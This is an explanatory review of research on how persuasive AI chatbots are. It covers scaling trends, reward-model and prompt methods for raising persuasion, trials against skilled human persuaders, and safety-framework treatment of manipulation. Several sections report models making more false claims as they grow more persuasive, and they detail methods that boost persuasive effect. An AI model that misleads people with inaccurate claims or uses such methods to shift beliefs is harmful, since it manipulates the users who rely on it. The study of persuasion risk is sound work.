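The second row is the best estimate of what scale alone adds, because the researchers held post-training constant. The third row is more relevant to forecasting a company's next model, which will have its developer's own post-training, but it is also the least certain. Its interval includes zero gain, and it relies on outside estimates of compute for the closed models. The figure for GPT-4.5, for instance, comes from industry insiders' remarks that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

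These intervals describe the average trend, and a single new model could be well above or below it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, with an estimated 5.5 times the compute, had an effect of 10.5 points, and Grok 3, with about 12 times the compute, had an effect of 9.1. In a direct comparison, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points less persuasive than the March version, though the two are thought to have had equal pretraining. A realistic forecast for one model at the next order of magnitude of compute is about 9 to 16 points, which allows for a 3.5-point deviation in either direction.

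If a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months, as Epoch AI's trend implies, the pooled estimate amounts to about 1.1 points a year from scale. AISI wrote that the gains from scale were modest compared with those from post-training. A summary by techUK, a technology trade association, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, lists first that persuasiveness "is increasing with scale", and then that targeted post-training can increase it further. Both summaries are accurate, but anyone who read only techUK's first point might expect far too much from the next larger model.

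### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive without making them larger. In one method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The other method worked much better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, one small and one large, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. Based on the trend for open models, getting the same gain from scale would take about 19 times the training compute.

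The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with roughly 50 times as much compute. Because anyone can download the small model, a forecast based on the largest companies' training runs would miss a system like this. But writing a dozen replies for every one sent makes each conversation more expensive, and building the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

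Those measurements gave Hackenburg and colleagues feedback that chatbots usually don't get. The usual lack of feedback is the weak point in Steinhardt's argument about models learning manipulation through practice. Using the feedback to select replies increased persuasion, at least for the open models.

For models that already had their developers' post-training, the reward model added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more similar replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that developers' post-training can have a much larger effect. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between them, so forecasters cannot assume that the next update will bring another gain.

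### Prompts and personal information

The software also picked one of eight prompts at random for each conversation. Some described a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt was only 1.4 points better than the basic one, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than no technique. The sentence or two of instructions to use facts and evidence therefore added more than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

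Personal information helped much less. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments they also gave details such as age, education and party. On average this added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than 1 point. This is good evidence against large gains from the kind of data a political campaign might hold, but weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's messages for years, because none of the models had comparable data.

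### More claims, and more false ones

The information prompt also led models to make more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

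The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained with it, so the reward model must also have favoured something else, such as better-chosen claims or a better tone.

A later trial, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more directly by holding some models to roughly 50 words per message, sent after about a minute and a half. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim removed, so extra claims may matter less when there are already many. These limits also made the conversation slower and less enjoyable, so fewer claims may not be the only cause.

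Many of the additional claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. Its accuracy ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, with a correlation of 0.84. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
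|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o updated from August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Information prompt for the March 2025 GPT-4o | Higher | 78% to 62% |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one large open model to use made-up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more false ones also did not predict a larger effect.

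In the 2026 trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy varied widely between the newer models, so a company could probably make a persuasive model more accurate, but listeners are unlikely to pressure it to do so.

To estimate the maximum combined effect of all the methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations from 2025 with the highest predicted effect, given the model, prompt, training and personalization. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or almost seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the study's average conversation. By the pooled trend, a frontier model would need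 more than 1,000 times as much compute to go from 10.6 points to 15.9 through scale alone, which would take between four and five years at the recent pace.

### Whether the 2024 forecast failed

The 2024 forecast covered static messages, and the little evidence since then supports it. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinion by 6.9 points and GPT-4o's by 6.1, a gain of 0.8 points with about 5.5 times the compute. This is a weak test because the two figures come from different experiments on different issues, but they show no sign of a sudden rise.

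Both the 2024 and 2025 studies found a steady gain in persuasion each time model size was multiplied by the same factor. The 2024 trend was steeper, at 2.9 points for ten times the parameters, against 1.6 points for ten times the compute in 2025. The two measures are nearly equivalent for the Qwen1.5 models, which appear in both studies, because all sizes were trained on similar amounts of text. The 2024 study predicted that the gain would stop because the best models already wrote clearly and stayed on topic.

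That reasoning does not apply to conversation. Both versions of GPT-4o could write clearly and stay on topic, yet one was 3.5 points more persuasive. In conversation, a model can answer a particular objection or bring up another fact, and models still differ in how well they do this.

The forecast's main fault was therefore that it was too narrow. Both of its limits were stated, but a reader in 2024 could easily have taken it to mean that AI persuasion in general was near its peak, and so dismissed Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion. A forecast about one way of improving a model is weak evidence about the others, and within a year researchers had found larger gains from conversation, post-training and prompts.

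### Newer models and the 2025 trend

Two sets of trials have since tested newer models. In the 2026 trial mentioned above, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had an average effect of about 12.9 points on a similar 0–100 scale. The trend from 2025 predicts a slightly larger effect of about 14.0 points. This is the sum of a starting value of 10.6 points, about 1.1 for a year of growth in compute, and about 2.3 for using the information prompt in every conversation.

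Even this rough match is weak evidence for the trend. The competitive debaters in the trial had chosen the ten issues because they expected to argue them well, which probably made the issues easier for AI too. Conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes. Nobody can place most of the models on the 2025 line, because their compute figures are unpublished. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model. If it is among the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, it had less than half the estimated compute of GPT-4.5, and something other than scale made it so persuasive.

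*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two trials with 19,145 participants. It measured the share of people who supported a policy, so its results can't be placed on the 2025 line either. But both trials included Grok 4, which makes it possible to compare two generations of the other companies' models. The table gives the effects on opinion about the minimum wage, in percentage points.

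| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 | Change relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 | +2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 | +4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 | +1.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 | – |

All three newer models improved relative to Grok 4, but the margin of error for each change is about 5 points either way. The second trial also differed from the first in that the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. The figures are compatible with that conclusion, but also with no improvement.

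Grok 4 provides better evidence about scale. It had the lowest average effect of the four models in the second trial, although its training run was still the largest with a public estimate in July 2026. This fits the weak relation between compute and persuasion among developers' own models in 2025.

The trials found different effects from prompts. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 study and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their conversations, persuasion was strongly related to urging people to act but had no clear relation to the use of sources and numbers. They tested only two issues, both familiar to most Americans, whereas the 2025 study covered hundreds, so new facts may have made less difference. For forecasting, this means that a prompt that worked on one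 generation of models may not work on the next.

### A trend in attitudes does not predict actions

These trends all concern opinions, but a campaign may care more about what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a model. The first of their two experiments compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed opinions and how many signatures it produced.

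With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two may still be related. The second experiment also suggested that any link is weak. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already did. A company could therefore release a model that scores several points higher in an opinion trial but is no better at getting people to sign.

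## Whether AI persuades better than people

Testing Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion requires having AI and people try to persuade the same kind of audience. Trends across models are not enough, because a model can become more persuasive every year and still be worse at it than a good salesperson. Researchers had run several such tests by mid-2026, and in the largest of them AI beat every group of people, including champion debaters, in written conversation. Evidence from outside paid trials is much scarcer and gives little reason to expect effects as large there.

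### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Superhuman persuasion, in the weakest sense, means that AI persuades better than an average person. A stricter definition requires AI to beat people who persuade for a living or have shown a talent for it, and the strictest requires it to beat everyone.

The result also depends on whether the AI and the people must write the same amount at the same pace. An AI system can write 300 words almost instantly, which no person can do. A campaign manager choosing between AI and human staff would want the comparison to include that speed, but someone who wants to know whether AI chooses better arguments would want length and pace to be equal.

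### Trials against ordinary people

Early evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with people from seven studies, which had 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

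The results varied much more than chance would produce. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence of how well newer models persuade in conversation. The model, format and subject together explained 82% of the variation, but with only 12 results, a formula with that many factors could fit well by chance.

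One of the seven studies, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), recruited 820 people to debate either another person or GPT-4, and collected 150 debates for each version of the experiment. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 82% higher than after a debate with a person. If 40% of people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a person, about 55% would reach it after debating GPT-4 with that information. Without the information, the share would be about 45%, and the difference from 40% could easily be chance.

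This trial tests only the weakest meaning of superhuman, because the human debaters were ordinary participants. Later work also casts doubt on the large benefit it found from personal data. In the 2025 trials with almost 77,000 people, personal information added less than half a point. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes another experiment in which messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because researchers use the data in different ways. The 2024 trial's estimate may also be too high because it had only 150 debates per version.

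Participants in most persuasion studies have little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying both sides. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Some quiz takers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader instead of a person.

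| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one, partly because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, which left little room for persuasion. The human persuaders had a motive to succeed, so this is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 debates provided that AI persuades better than an average person. They had no special skill, so it doesn't show that AI persuades better than skilled people.

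### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on skilled persuaders comes from the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI models competed against five groups of people. Nobody told the participants whether their persuader was human.

The first group was 132 ordinary online workers. To find talented persuaders, the researchers also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best performer could win £1,000.

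| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each advantage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain any of them. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

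Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

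### The contest at human typing speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did about as well as the coached debaters, with an interval for the difference from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

At equal speed, then, AI was not superhuman by the stricter standard, though it matched coached champions and had about twice the effect of an ordinary online worker. Its advantage over experts came from how much it could write. The trial's rules may have exaggerated that advantage, because they kept human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaign worker could do.

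Whether the advantage will exist in practice matters more to a forecaster than the reason for it. People cannot learn to type 300 words in a second, so training them is unlikely to close the gap in written conversation. In spoken conversation, the advantage could shrink or disappear because both sides are limited by how fast a listener can follow.

### Whether anyone can still beat AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two trials. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. The estimates cover 275 people because the coached debaters are counted twice.

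These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. The method pulls each person's result towards their group's average, which would hide a rare, exceptionally good persuader. Without that adjustment, one person's score is very noisy. If ratings vary by 20 points after the usual corrections, a score based on 20 conversations has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The unadjusted scores did not suggest that anyone was better than AI, but they could not rule it out. The trials also included no politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and no persuaders the listener already knew.

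By mid-2026, the persuasion half of Altman's prediction had come true by the middle standard, because AI persuaded strangers in writing better than trained people did. Whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when that arrives, and Demis Hassabis still thought AGI was years away. No one has tested whether AI meets the strictest standard, which is persuading better than any person in any setting.

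### Elections, and how long the effects last

Opinions about a presidential candidate may be harder to change than opinions about a policy. In experiments during the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the US experiment, about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

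The effects were larger than those Lin and colleagues considered typical of video advertisements. That comparison does not test any of the three meanings of superhuman, because no person tried to persuade the same voters in conversation. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

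About a third of the effect in these election experiments remained after more than a month, close to the 36% to 42% that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 trials. The effects of conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have lasted better. When people named a theory themselves and discussed it with GPT-4, their belief in it fell by about 21%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

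The longest follow-up comes from the expert trials. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies they had discussed, in most cases about ten months after the discussion. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI still had an advantage of 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

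The decline seems to be steep at first and slower later. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months, but 14% remained. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different trials. A campaign conversation in the last week before a vote could therefore matter several times as much as one held months earlier.

### Donations and petitions

The last of the expert trials measured persuasion with real money, a harder test than a rating scale. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give, but most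 of its advantage came from larger gifts.

This is the clearest case of AI outperforming professionals at their own job, though the conditions differed from their usual work. The canvassers had to type, so they could not use their voice or manner to persuade. Participants could also give away at most £1, from money the researchers had just given them. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much people gave.

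Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments on whether talking to AI makes people more likely to sign a petition, which is a public commitment. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments on face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and many had found effects no larger than these. But the earlier experiments used different petitions and participants, so the comparison does not establish that AI would collect more signatures than a canvasser.

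### Reaching people whom nobody pays to listen

In all of these trials, researchers paid people to take part, and participants who ignored the persuader would have been wasting their own time, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text.

Campaigns in 2026 provide some figures on how many people reply. During a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor sent messages from an AI assistant to voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received them and just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a firm that runs similar campaigns said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation as long as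 those in the trials.

If everyone who replied in Wisconsin had moved by 12.9 points, the average in the expert trials, the average shift among all 1.1 million recipients would be about 0.12 points, and it would shrink over the following months. The true figure could be lower, since many replies are probably short or hostile, or higher if undecided voters are easier to move. Nobody has published a measured effect on votes. Northeastern Global News reported that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 US midterm elections. Turnout is a different outcome, but an effect of that size is normal for mass texting.

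Survey results can also fail to carry over to real campaigns that don't use AI. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a randomised trial with about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a computer model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust election officials. Roughly half received videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about how elections work. The campaign did not increase their trust, although similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments.

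A trial of AI conversations in ordinary life would be much better evidence. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a plan for one on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections, with participants who doubt that the elections are fair. Even in this trial, people would have to agree to take part.

Most of the advantage a campaign gains from AI should cancel out, because rival campaigns would also use it. If one side's canvassers move opinion by 7 points and the other side's AI moves it by 13, the AI side gains 6 points among people who talk to both. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that once both sides use AI, influence could pass to the companies that make the models, because they can decide which positions a model will produce arguments for.

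### Assistants that people talk to every day

The argument from low reply rates does not apply to an assistant that people choose to open. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Altman's later worry, that a widely used model might shift a society's beliefs without anyone intending it, is about these conversations, not campaign texts.

A long relationship with a user could make AI more persuasive than any of the trials suggest. The persuaders in the expert trials were strangers to their listeners, and messages from people the listener knows can be unusually effective. An assistant or companion can also return to a subject many times. If ten conversations each produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, the total would be 19 points. However, the later conversations might only repeat what the person had already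 heard and add little.

In the one relevant experiment, a quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while human persuaders did not. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, and quiz takers learned to distrust it. Someone whose assistant has been right about recipes, tax forms and software for a year has no such reason for distrust, and could still trust it when it is wrong or one-sided about a single political question.

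None of these trials followed people who had used the same assistant or companion for months. Forecasters should therefore treat the effect of a long relationship as unknown, rather than assume it is close to the effect of one conversation with a stranger.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, rated models on four risks, including persuasion. A model would get the top rating, "critical", if its output could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The results from 2026 are far below that level. The best models won over about half of the people who opposed a policy, and raised donations by about 20p out of the £1 that donors had just been given.

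OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories on April 15, 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

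The announcement did not specify which of the five conditions persuasion failed to meet. Trials had already measured persuasion well, so it most likely failed on severity or on the condition that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. The later follow-up partly supports OpenAI on the last condition, since most of the change in opinion had disappeared within ten months. But a country cannot rerun an election that was held before the change faded.

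Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. The post also cites an evaluation generated by OpenAI's model o3, which included a recommendation to bring persuasion back at least as a research category.

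Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) went in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework to cover models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants.

Under the current wording, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI probably dropped the category because it also considered the harm slow and reversible, so the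 two companies may disagree less about the danger than about whether this kind of framework should cover slow dangers.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published the design of a study that measures how often a model attempts manipulation and how well the manipulation works. Participants are randomly assigned to a group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model with no explicit instructions to do so. The third group is useful for examining Altman's later worry because it can reveal influence that nobody asked for.

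OpenAI partly reversed course in May, when its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, where it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI began rewriting its older Preparedness Framework in August, but it did so because a model had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

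Monitoring can catch a covert campaign that uses OpenAI's models, but OpenAI cannot use it to measure a new model's persuasiveness before release. Google does test for persuasiveness, but its threshold does not quantify "substantially" or severe harm. So two forecasters could agree that the next model will move opinion by 15 points and still disagree about whether it will reach Google's threshold.
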